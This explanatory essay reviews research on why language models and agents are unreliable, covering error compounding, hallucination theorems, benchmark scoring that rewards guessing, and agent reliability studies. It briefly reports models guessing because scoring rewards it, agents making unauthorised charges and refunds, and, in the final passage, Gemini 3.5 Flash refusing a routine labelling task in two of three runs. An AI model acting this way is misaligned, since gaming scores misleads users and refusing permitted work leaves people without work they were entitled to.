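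The team tested the method on 15 models and 16,108 questions. The table gives results for four of the models, from the preprint by Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025). Discrimination here describes the assessor's predictions rather than the model's own confidence, and a score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Model | Accuracy | Discrimination, familiar benchmarks | Discrimination, new benchmarks |
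|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 405B | 68% | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o | 71% | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| o1-mini | 77% | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| o1 | 84% | 0.85 | 0.71 |

The two reasoning models were more accurate, but the assessor was worse at predicting their failures on benchmarks it had not trained on. The researchers attribute this partly to gaps in the range of questions and partly to a shortage of questions hard enough to challenge the best models. If they are right, a broader set with more hard questions would improve the assessor without any change to the models.

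In *ADeLe predicts the success of AI*, a press release on AlphaGalileo, Fernando Martínez-Plumed, an author of both studies, said the method could predict with around 90% accuracy whether a model would solve a new task. That figure means little without a baseline. Someone who predicted that o1 would succeed on every question in this collection would be right 84% of the time but would predict none of the failures.

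The authors have also accepted part of the experts' objection about missing reasoning models. In a summary quoted by AlphaGalileo, they say that such models show "real and quantifiable improvements over standard models", including at understanding what a user is asking. They propose sending each question to the model most likely to answer it correctly, rejecting questions likely to lead to serious errors, and identifying areas of safe use. These proposals change the system around the model, and their usefulness depends on the assessor working on unfamiliar questions. With o1 on a new benchmark, the assessor ranked a failure above a success in nearly three out of ten comparisons.

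## Do the errors come from architecture, training or scoring?

Replacing the transformer will make models more reliable only if the transformer causes their errors. The errors may instead come from training, which can teach a model to answer when it should decline, or from scoring, since a test that gives no credit for "I don't know" encourages developers to build models that guess. Different errors may have different causes, in which case a new architecture would fix only some of them.

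### The argument that errors compound

The best-known argument that the errors come from architecture was made by Yann LeCun when he was Meta's chief AI scientist. Language models are autoregressive, so each new token depends partly on the model's own earlier output. Suppose each token has a probability e of making a correct answer impossible. An answer of n tokens is then right with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. If e is 1%, a 100-token answer is right 37% of the time and a 1,000-token answer about once in 23,000 attempts. Cutting e to 0.01% raises the second figure to 90%, but a 100,000-token answer would still almost always be wrong. On this argument, better training lets models give longer correct answers, but accuracy still falls towards zero as answers get longer.

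LeCun repeated the conclusion that "Auto-Regressive LLMs are doomed" at a seminar in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*. He wants to replace such models with a Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, which predicts abstract representations instead of tokens.

*Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026) notes that the algebra is correct. The dispute is therefore about whether real systems fit the formula's assumptions, which are that errors are independent and cannot be corrected. LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, according to Sawtell-Rickson's *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (2025).

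A reply in the discussion of *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* disputes the assumption that models cannot correct their mistakes. A model can revise a wrong intermediate result and reach the right answer, so the probability of error can fall as the text gets longer. LeCun's formula still holds if e counts only mistakes the model cannot recover from. But then nobody can estimate e from how often models make mistakes, and e need not stay constant. If the chance of an unrecoverable mistake were 1% at the first token, a quarter of that at the second, a ninth of that at the third and so on, even an infinitely long answer would be right 98% of the time.

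Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that most tokens carry little risk. They cite measurements suggesting that only about 9% of tokens in ordinary text depend on distant context. If 90 tokens in a 1,000-token answer each have a 1% error rate and the rest are safe, the answer is right 40% of the time, compared with once in 23,000 attempts if every token carried that risk. Accuracy still falls exponentially with length if the share of risky tokens stays the same, so a 10,000-token answer would be right about once in 8,500 attempts. Arbuzov and colleagues avoid this only by assuming that the number of risky tokens grows more slowly than the answer, and they acknowledge that nobody has yet measured all the quantities in their model together.

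Showing that errors aren't independent doesn't show that long answers are reliable, because dependent errors can also make accuracy fall faster than independent ones would. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) gave models repetitive tasks with a single correct output. Accuracy was nearly perfect on short sequences, then dropped to zero faster than exponentially because earlier steps affected the error rate at later ones.

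### Long tasks with no planning

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) draws a more hopeful conclusion from LeCun's assumptions. If each step succeeds with probability p, a model can complete about ln(s)/ln(p) steps with success rate s. A model that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of finishing 69 steps, and one that gets 99.9% right has the same chance of finishing 693. A gain of 0.9 percentage points, which would barely show on a test of single steps, therefore lets a model finish tasks ten times as long at the same success rate.

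They then checked whether accuracy per step stays constant. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with numbers. In every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The researchers supplied all the knowledge and the plan, so the model only had to execute the plan. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step. Yet even for the best of this group, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no errors fell below 50% within 15 turns. Larger models lasted longer, but accuracy per turn fell as the run went on.

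Part of the decline came from the models' own mistakes. When the researchers put more wrong totals into the record of earlier turns, accuracy at turn 100 fell. This effect, which they call self-conditioning, persisted in models with more than 200 billion parameters. It disappeared in Qwen3 models with reasoning enabled, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Two possible reasons, neither of which involves replacing the transformer, are that reinforcement learning rewards success at the task instead of a likely continuation of the text, and that the software removes earlier reasoning from the record.

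Reasoning also helped models do more in a single turn. The researchers measured the longest list of words whose numbers each model could add with at least 80% accuracy. DeepSeek-V3 could not get past six words when answering directly, while its reasoning version, R1, managed more than 100. GPT-5 reached 2,176, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If its steps failed independently, GPT-5 made an error that ruined the answer about once in 10,000 steps.

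Architecture may still matter. Qwen3-Next, which combines standard attention with another mechanism, did better than larger models that use standard attention alone. But Sinha and colleagues describe their results as observations about current models and "not inherent properties of transformers". The task, adding numbers, is also much simpler than most work people give to agents.

*Intrinsic Stability Limits of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) presents a more formal argument similar to LeCun's, deriving an exponential decline from idealised assumptions about the noise in each step. In this analysis, splitting a task into segments with a reset between them suppresses the decline. Developers can add such resets in the software around the network.

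### Do agents have a half-life?

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied similar reasoning to more realistic tasks. He used data from METR, a research organisation that times people on software and research tasks and then tests AI agents on the same tasks. METR summarises each agent's performance by its time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that METR predicts the agent will complete with a given probability, usually 50%.

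Ord proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute of human work in a task, so its success rate falls exponentially with task length. An agent that completes half of one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, would be about a third of its 50% horizon, and its 99% horizon about one-seventieth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR estimated an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. That ratio is about one-quarter, and Ord judged the difference from one-third to be within the margin of error. He suggested that long tasks are chains of subtasks and that agents are poor at recovering when they fail one.

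Ord no longer assumes a constant failure rate. Hamilton (2026) reanalysed METR's data with a Weibull curve, in which the chance of success on a task of length t is exp(−(λt)^κ). Here λ sets the overall failure rate, and κ sets how that rate changes as the task goes on. The rate is constant if κ is 1 and falls if κ is below 1. Hamilton found κ below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for people. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted the finding and put the typical value for AI agents at about 0.6. The table shows what these values imply for agents and people with the same 50% horizon.

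| Task length | Constant rate (κ = 1) | AI agents (κ = 0.6) | People (κ = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-eighth of the 50% horizon | 92% | 82% | 73% |
| The 50% horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Eight times the 50% horizon | 0.4% | 9% | 22% |

Assuming a constant rate therefore underestimated success on long tasks and overestimated it on short ones. λ fell as models improved, but κ did not correlate with model size. This is some evidence of a weakness that scaling doesn't fix. Ord had written in 2025 that a real difference between models and people would suggest an inefficiency in the current approach to AI.

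It is poor evidence about architecture, however, because the models share training methods as well as a broad network design. The falling failure rate may also be partly an illusion. If some tasks are riskier per minute than others, the average rate will seem to fall even if each task's rate is constant, because the tasks that agents survive longest tend to be the safer ones. Combining people of different abilities has the same effect on the human curve. Hamilton warns that the data are limited and finds that METR's type of curve fits about as well as the Weibull.

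### The case for hybrid systems

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, wants developers to combine neural networks with symbolic methods, which follow explicit rules. In the 2026 Antithesis interview *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson*, he argued that pure language models are fundamentally limited and that AI companies have quietly begun using symbolic methods, for example in Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code. He told *Communications of the ACM* that AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, is a successful hybrid of the two approaches.

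Marcus has drawn support from a study by Apple researchers in which reasoning models failed on longer versions of puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, he wrote that language models are "no substitute for good well-specified conventional algorithms". Sinha and colleagues dispute that such failures show an inability to reason, because the models followed the right plan for many steps before making a mistake. On either view, a user who needs the puzzle solved has good reason to use a conventional program.

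Marcus is right that a correct program gives a guarantee that training a neural network doesn't. A calculator is as reliable on the ten-thousandth sum as on the first. But connecting a model to a calculator doesn't change the network itself, only the system around it. If Claude Code counts as a hybrid, developers can build hybrids without giving up the transformer. The guarantee also covers only the calculation. The model must still choose the right tool and enter the right numbers, and no exact procedure exists for tasks such as working out from a rambling email what a customer wants.

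The usual objection to building in more rules is the "bitter lesson", an argument by the computer scientist Richard Sutton. According to Scientific American, he observed that systems using large amounts of data and computation have repeatedly overtaken those built on human insights, as happened in chess. Many researchers think he overstated the argument. It is also a weaker objection to giving a model a calculator than to writing rules for everything the model does.

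### Is some hallucination unavoidable?

A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a model presents as fact. Some theorems appear to show that hallucination is inevitable. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a 2024 theorem by Xu and colleagues. They defined hallucination as any mismatch between a computable model and a computable function that gives the true answers, and proved that no language model can avoid mismatches on every possible input.

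That result gives no reason to replace the transformer, because any new model that runs on an ordinary computer would also be computable. It also doesn't show how often the mismatches occur, and would hold even if they occurred on only one in a trillion inputs. Under its definition, "I don't know" is a mismatch whenever the function has an answer, although few users would call that a hallucination.

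Kalai and colleagues proved a more informative result about base models in their 2025 paper. They start from the idea that producing true statements is at least as hard as recognising them. Anyone can turn a base model into a crude truth detector by counting a statement as true if the model gives it a probability above some threshold. If this detector makes many mistakes, the model must also generate many falsehoods:

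error rate of the model ≥ 2 × error rate of the detector − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid responses, |E| is the number of wrong ones, and δ measures a form of miscalibration. For a question about someone's birthday, |V|/|E| is tiny because there are 364 wrong dates. δ is usually small after pre-training, since a model with a large δ could improve its predictions just by rescaling its probabilities. The remaining term is the detector's error rate, which is high for facts that follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

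The proof does not depend on transformers or on predicting one word at a time, so a different network trained to match the same distribution of text would have the same problem. The result also does not make hallucination inevitable after post-training. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a database and a calculator could answer a fixed set of questions and reply "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate, though it would be useless for most purposes. Other theorems they cite show that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid outputs or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. These theorems establish a trade-off between errors and breadth, and developers can choose a different point on it without a new architecture.

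### Why tests reward guessing

If only right answers earn a point, a model with probability p of being right scores p points on average by answering and 0 by leaving a blank. Guessing therefore raises the expected score whenever p is above zero, even if the guess is a birthday picked at random.

If a wrong answer loses L points, answering earns an average of p − (1 − p)L, which is above zero only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). An examiner who wants models to answer only when their confidence is above t can therefore set L to t/(1 − t). The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. A model with a 60% chance of being right would gain an average of 0.2 points by answering with the 1-point penalty, but lose 0.6 with the 3-point penalty.

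Penalties of this kind are common in exams for people but rare in tests of AI. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its marking guide could rank that answer below one with factual errors. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that formal limits and flawed data guarantee some hallucination, and that incentives to guess amplify it.

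In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested how scoring affects whether a simple safeguard is worth using. A model answers a question twice, judges whether the two answers agree, and declines to answer if they don't. They tried it on four leading models with SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. The table gives approximate results when the models weren't told how wrong answers would be scored.

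| Model | Right answers, without → with safeguard | Wrong answers, without → with safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the safeguard for all four models, even though it removed about two-thirds of three models' wrong answers. When the researchers added the scoring rule to each question, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty they tried, including zero.

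Stating the rule also helped without the safeguard. With a penalty of 1 point, GPT-5's average score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. But at penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by leaving every question blank. They declined to answer more often as the penalty rose, but not often enough. Incentives can explain why a model guesses when its confidence is low, but these models' confidence was also badly miscalibrated.

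The experiment shows that different scoring rules would favour different systems, but not that developers would train models differently if popular benchmarks changed their rules. As Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, users rarely state a penalty for wrong answers when they ask a question. A model that declines to answer only when a penalty is stated would therefore still guess in ordinary use.

### What post-training does to confidence

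Pre-training tends to produce good calibration, because it rewards probabilities that match the data. Post-training can undo this. OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, reproduced by Kalai and colleagues, show that the model was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. One reason, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, is that human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. Zhou and colleagues also blame developers' attempts to build models that are "never evasive".

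Post-training can harm reliability, but the same methods have reduced some hallucinations, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Some evidence also suggests that models retain usable information about their own uncertainty. *The System Hallucination Scale* cites research in which larger models were reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. Developers can train a model to act on this information where it exists.

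One way is to include the penalty t/(1 − t) in the training reward, not only in the test score. Another is to have the model state a confidence c with each answer. The model earns 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the square of the difference between c and that 1 or 0. If p is the probability that the answer is right, the average reward is p − p(1 − c)² − (1 − p)c², which is highest when c equals p. The average reward is then p², so the model still gains by becoming more accurate.

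Penalising errors could train a model to stop answering questions. Suppose a model is right on 30% of questions but can't distinguish them from the rest. With a threshold of 50%, it would score highest by never answering. The method therefore depends on how well the model can separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

Two small OpenAI models show how much abstention can help and hurt, although they may differ in more than their training. On SimpleQA, GPT-5-mini, the later model, declined 63% of questions, while o4-mini declined 3%.

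| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 79% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 57% |

GPT-5-mini gave 56 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions and about five fewer right ones. It is the worse model by accuracy alone, but it is much safer for someone who would believe a wrong answer. Although abstention removed most of the errors, the model was still wrong more often than right when it did answer.

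### Which errors disappear?

Researchers can separate the three explanations by keeping the architecture fixed, changing only the scoring or the training, and seeing which errors go away. Kalai and colleagues made one such comparison by telling GPT-5-mini that only right answers would earn credit. Its wrong answers rose from 21% to 77% of questions, while its right answers rose only from 16% to 22%. The model's weights were the same in both cases, so neither its architecture nor its training can explain the difference.

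Changing the training can remove errors that look like design flaws. When asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten trials, though there is only one. Language models typically receive such a word as a few tokens rather than separate letters, which makes counting letters awkward. DeepSeek-R1 has the same limitation, but it was trained to reason and counts the letters reliably by first spelling out the word.

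Some errors do come from architecture. Trigram models, which were common in the 1980s and 1990s, predict each word from only the previous two. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence beginning with "He", a trigram model uses only "out of" in both cases. It therefore makes the same prediction for both, though one should continue with "her mind" and the other with "his mind", so it must be wrong at least half the time across the two sentences. More data or a harsher penalty for mistakes won't help, but a network that uses more of the preceding words can solve the problem.

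The nearest equivalent in these experiments is DeepSeek-V3's failure to add more than six numbers without writing out its working. Sinha and colleagues link such failures to theoretical research on why transformers need intermediate steps for sequential tasks. The limit is plausibly architectural, but developers can avoid much of it by letting the model write those steps.

If retraining removes an error, fixing it did not require a new architecture, but if the error remains, developers may just not have found the right training method. Self-conditioning, for example, persisted in much larger models but disappeared in models trained to reason. To attribute errors to architecture with any confidence, researchers would need to find ones that persist across many training methods and disappear when only the architecture changes.

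Zhou and colleagues found in 2024 that models had become less likely to avoid answering questions, probably because of post-training. They also found that models fail easy tasks, but the cause of those failures is harder to identify. Developers could test whether training is responsible by further training such a model with extra penalties for errors on easy questions, then counting its errors on easy questions it has never seen.

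## Do newer models show the same trend?

Models released since the 2024 study are more accurate and, by several measures, more dependable. Agents now state their confidence more accurately and break fewer rules. They are still poor at recognising which of their own answers are wrong, and whether they have become more consistent depends on how researchers calculate consistency. Flaws in the tests explain some of the apparent lack of progress.

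### Twelve measures for AI agents

The most detailed later study is by Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University. Its final version, published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, dating from March 2024 to May 2026. A preprint from February 2026 covered 14 models over a shorter period, so figures quoted from the study can differ.

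The agents worked on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require steps such as browsing the web, reading files and running code. In τ-bench, agents serve simulated airline customers. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks, because other researchers had found errors in the rest. With so few tasks, an agent that gets 80% right could easily be eight percentage points better or worse than it appears.

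Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also had GPT-4o reword each task in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations. In separate runs, they made some of the agent's tools fail or changed the format of the data the tools returned. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o then checked the record of the run for rule violations, such as changing a booking without permission.

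| Group | What the twelve measures cover |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, the same mix of actions, the same order of actions and a similar cost |
| Robustness | How much accuracy survives tool failures, format changes and rewording |
| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination, and the Brier score, which combines the two |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are |

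The overall reliability score is the average of the first three groups. Rabanser and colleagues leave out safety because an average could conceal a rare disaster. A reviewer on PREreview, a preprint review site, questioned the equal weights and asked whether overlapping measures count the same quality twice.

### What improved and what did not

Accuracy rose steadily with release date, while overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* shows the same pattern in the newest models. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7 were noticeably more accurate than earlier models, but GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors on GAIA.

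Trends in accuracy and reliability are harder to compare than they seem because reliability scores start so high. The tracker's least accurate agent gets 16.7% of tasks right but has a reliability score of 0.69. The top-ranked agent gets 74.6% right and scores 0.87. On a 100-point scale, accuracy differs by 58 points and reliability by only 18. But the top-ranked agent's failure rate is 70% lower and its shortfall from perfect reliability is 58% lower, so the two improvements are much closer in relative terms.

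The individual measures are more informative than the overall score. Calibration improved clearly, especially in Claude models, but some of that gain follows automatically from higher accuracy. An agent that always reports full confidence has a calibration error equal to its failure rate. If its accuracy rose from 0.5 to 0.8, its calibration score would too, even if it were no better at recognizing its own mistakes. One agent on the tracker fits this profile almost exactly, with 80.0% accuracy, a calibration score of 0.80 and discrimination of 0.54, where 0.5 is chance. The top-ranked agent does better, with a calibration score of 0.93 and discrimination of 0.75.

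Calibration also penalizes overconfidence and underconfidence equally, though underconfidence is usually the safer mistake. On GAIA, Claude Opus 4.7 was the only consistently underconfident model. On τ-bench, every agent was severely overconfident.

Discrimination has hardly improved on GAIA, and some recent models are worse than older ones. Newer models did somewhat better on τ-bench, where a simulated customer's reactions may help an agent notice that something has gone wrong. Even there, most models would have been about as accurate on the remaining tasks if they had declined tasks at random as if they had declined those on which they reported the least confidence. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 would have done modestly better by using their reported confidence. The PREreview reviewer objected that self-reported confidence is a poor guide to uncertainty. Rabanser and colleagues chose it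 because most people who use leading models have no practical alternative.

Agents coped well with tool failures and format changes, but the failure test was mild. The researchers' code interferes with 20% of tool calls, then retries each one up to three times, with recovery chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three retries fail 10.5% of the time (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), so an agent sees a failure in about 2% of its calls. Rewording caused more trouble. Most leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, but several lost a lot on GAIA, where a small misreading can lead an agent to run a completely different web search.

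Rule-following improved the most convincingly. The least accurate agent on the tracker completed 67% of tasks without a violation, and several of the most accurate did so on 97% or more. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations on τ-bench, and serious violations were rare. These results depend on GPT-4o's judgement, and the PREreview reviewer points out that the study doesn't fully test it.

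### An error in the consistency formula

In the February preprint, Rabanser and colleagues calculated the consistency of outcomes on each task as 1 − s²/[p̂(1 − p̂)]. Here p̂ is the share of runs that succeeded and s² is the sample variance, which is the sum of squared differences from p̂ divided by K − 1, where K is the number of runs. (They also added a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero.)

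The formula doesn't work for pass-or-fail results. The squared differences add up to Kp̂(1 − p̂), so s² is Kp̂(1 − p̂)/(K − 1). Dividing by p̂(1 − p̂) leaves K/(K − 1), whatever the success rate. With five runs, every task with mixed outcomes scores 1 − 5/4 = −0.25, which the researchers' software replaced with zero.

| Successes in five runs | February score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 5 | 1 | 1 |
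| 1 or 4 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 2 or 3 | 0 | 0.04 |

The February score was thus the share of tasks on which all five runs had the same outcome. In a blog post about the preprint, Rabanser and colleagues gave scores between 30% and 75%. Those scores are still informative, but they depend heavily on the number of runs. An agent with a 90% chance of success on each task would score 59% with five runs and 35% with ten.

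Four readers noticed the mistake, and the final version uses (2p̂ − 1)² instead. Princeton University attributes the error to using the sample variance rather than the variance of the observed runs, which is p̂(1 − p̂). That explanation is incomplete, because changing only the variance would be no better, giving 1 − 1 = 0 for every mixed task. The corrected formula also divides by 1/4, the largest variance a pass-or-fail task can have, which gives 1 − 4p̂(1 − p̂) = (2p̂ − 1)².

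The same update fixed two problems with GAIA. Agents could find the right answers in a file they had access to or on websites that host the benchmark. They also failed every task that involved an Excel spreadsheet, because a software component was missing. Both problems would have made agents look more consistent than they were, since copied answers are always right and the missing component always caused a failure.

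### How much of consistency is just accuracy?

Rabanser and colleagues want their measures to be independent of accuracy, which is why they originally divided by p̂(1 − p̂). The corrected formula omits this division, so the score can rise with accuracy even if failures stay random, as with the erratic customer-service agent. Agents that nearly always fail also score well. On the tracker, the agent with 16.7% accuracy has an outcome consistency of 0.80, close to the 0.85 of the agent with 80.0% accuracy. An agent with 50.3% accuracy has the lowest score, 0.55.

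A fairer comparison would use the share of variation in outcomes that comes from differences between tasks, which is how Zhou and colleagues' prompting stability treats wording. With five runs, an estimate of that share is

1 − 1.25(1 − C)/[4a(1 − a)]

where C is the corrected outcome consistency, a is the agent's accuracy, and the factor of 1.25 allows for the small number of runs. At any accuracy between 0 and 100%, an agent that always fails the same tasks scores 1, and one whose failures are random scores about 0. Applying this to the tracker's 15 agents changes the picture.

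| Accuracy of agents | Number of agents | Average outcome consistency | Average after adjusting for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17–28% | 3 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| 44–71% | 8 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| 75–80% | 4 | 0.84 | 0.71 |

In the published scores, the least accurate agents are more consistent than those with middling accuracy. After the adjustment, consistency rises with accuracy across the whole range. The adjusted estimate is rough because each row of the tracker appears to average two benchmarks, so a gap between an agent's results on the two counts as a difference between tasks. Still, it suggests that the more accurate agents, which tend to be newer, are more consistent than the published scores imply.

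The same problem weakens the study's finding that smaller models in a family are often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more from run to run because they can solve a task in more ways. That is plausible for the order of actions, which varied more than the choice of actions in every agent. But a small model's outcomes may look consistent because it keeps failing. Models within families such as Claude and GPT also differ in more than size, and their developers don't publish parameter counts.

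The comparison over time has another weakness. The researchers turned off random token sampling where they could, but reasoning models don't allow this and ran on their default settings. Since reasoning models are fairly recent, some of the newer agents had a source of variation that older ones lacked.

### When the answer key is wrong

As models approach perfect accuracy, mistakes in the test become a larger share of their apparent errors, which can make continued improvement look like a plateau. Suppose 4% of a test's answer key is wrong, and the test marks a model as mistaken whenever it gets one of those questions right. If the model cuts its true error rate tenfold, from 2% to 0.2%, its measured error rate falls only from 5.9% to 4.2%.

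Wrong answer keys also distort measures of confidence. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents looked much better calibrated on the 26 checked τ-bench tasks than on the full set, because confident, correct answers were no longer marked wrong. Consistency didn't reliably improve. That makes sense, because an agent that gives the right answer five times and gets no credit still has five identical outcomes.

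Errors in the answer key can even make discrimination appear to decline as a model improves. Suppose a model's confidence ranks a right answer above a real error 90% of the time. If 4% of the answer key were wrong and the model's true error rate were 20%, its measured discrimination would be about 0.84. If the true error rate fell to 2%, measured discrimination would fall to about 0.64, because most of the apparent errors would be right answers marked wrong. Rabanser and colleagues used all 165 tasks in GAIA's validation set, so wrong answers in its key could explain part of the disappointing result there.

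Vendrow and colleagues measured how common such flaws are in fifteen older, easy benchmarks. They gave the questions to several leading models, inspected every question that at least one model got wrong, and corrected the answer or removed the question if it was flawed. Flaws in the benchmark accounted for 77% of the models' errors on SVAMP, a set of simple mathematics problems, and 48% on GSM8K. Their method can't catch a wrong answer in the benchmark if every model agrees with it. It may also slightly overstate the models' accuracy, since people looked for flaws only in questions that a model got wrong.

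Real errors remained after the cleaning, but larger models made fewer of them. The table shows the average error rate on the cleaned text benchmarks for models available in January 2025.

| Family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | Haiku: 6.9% | Sonnet (October version): 1.1% |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini: 6.9% | GPT-4o (November version): 2.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 | Flash: 7.0% | Pro: 4.2% |
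| Llama 3.1 | 70B: 4.0% | 405B: 1.9% |
| Mistral | Small: 11.1% | Large: 3.5% |

This differs from the 2024 study, in which GPT-4 was not clearly better than GPT-3.5 on easy questions. OpenAI's reasoning model o1, at its highest effort setting, made no errors on ten of the fifteen benchmarks. It could still have weaknesses there, since a model with a true error rate of 1% would have about a 6% chance of a perfect score on the 273 questions in the cleaned SVAMP set. But these results are much closer to the safe range of easy tasks that Zhou and colleagues looked for and found only once.

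But reasoning models were not always more reliable. On one reading-comprehension benchmark, o3-mini got 35 of 164 questions wrong, while GPT-4o got seven wrong. Some failures followed odd patterns. When asked which of two events happened second, three models named the first over 85% of the time. An early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to round up division results that were already whole numbers. For example, it calculated that a school trip needed exactly 737 buses, then answered 738. It made this mistake on 20% of similar problems whose answer was a prime number.

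*Humanity's First Exam* showed that more recent models still fail some simple tasks. Nobody would predict these failures from the difficulty of the tasks, but once someone has found such a pattern, it is easy to test for and work around.

### Does rewording still cause failures?

*Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 46 models still follow instructions when the prompt changes slightly. The 541 original prompts come from IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as writing at least 400 words. Each prompt has nine variants. Three reword it, three add a harmless extra request, and three change a detail of the task, for example asking for around 450 words. A model passes only if it follows the instructions in all ten versions.

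GPT-5 passed 95.9% of the original prompts but only 78.4% of the sets of ten, a relative drop of 18.3%. Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model in its family, had the largest drop, at 61.8%. Some drop is expected, because any model that sometimes fails will do worse when it has to succeed ten times. The last column below shows how often each model would pass all ten if it had its original success rate on every version and its failures were independent.

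| Model | Original prompt | All ten versions | All ten, if failures were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9% | 78.4% | 66% |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B-Instruct | 92.1% | 71.0% | 44% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 61.6% | 27.9% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.0% | 22.2% | 0.4% |

Every model in the table did better than it would have if its failures were independent, so they cluster on particular requests. The test also mixes sensitivity to wording with the difficulty of the new requirements. GPT-5 passed 90.4% of sets containing only the original prompt and its three rewordings, so rewording alone accounts for a fairly small part of the drop.

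By this measure, reliability has risen faster than accuracy. Between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-5, the share of original prompts passed rose by 34 percentage points, while the share of complete sets passed rose by about 50. Princeton's finding that reliability lags behind accuracy therefore doesn't always hold. A score that requires ten successes in a row is bound to rise steeply as a model nears perfection, and a score that starts at 0.69 is bound to rise slowly.

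Larger models generally did better on the sets of ten. The exception was Qwen3, whose 14-billion-parameter model passed more complete sets than its 32-billion-parameter model, despite being slightly less accurate on the original prompts. Dong and colleagues take this to mean that beyond a certain size a model is big enough to be reliable, but one pair of models is weak evidence for that. Reasoning for longer made the larger Qwen model less reliable, though it usually helped other models.

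The two Llama models offer better evidence about the cause because both have 70 billion parameters. Llama 3.1 passed 57.1% of complete sets, and Llama 3.3 passed 71.0%. Parameter count can't explain that gain, and Dong and colleagues credit the training method. They also improved a smaller model's score by training it on similar sets of prompts, while training it on general instructions slightly lowered its score.

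Dong and colleagues also asked two small Qwen models to predict whether they would follow a prompt. The models' stated confidence was barely better than chance, with discrimination of 0.55 and 0.52. A simple classifier using the models' internal activations from before they answered reached 0.76 for both. The activations therefore contained information about likely failures that was missing from the models' stated confidence.

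### Accurate answers, failed runs

A model can also fail by leaving a task unfinished. In *Beyond accuracy*, Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models a 60-question medical exam and asked them to fill in eight details about each question, such as its topic and difficulty. They ran each model three times through its ordinary website in late May and early June 2026.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 got every detail right in all three runs. Gemini 3.5 Flash also got every detail right in the one run it completed, but it refused the task in the other two. The platform cut off one of Kimi K2.6's runs after too many steps. GPT-5.5 finished every run but got all eight details right for only 26% of questions, largely because it shortened the descriptions of what each question tested.

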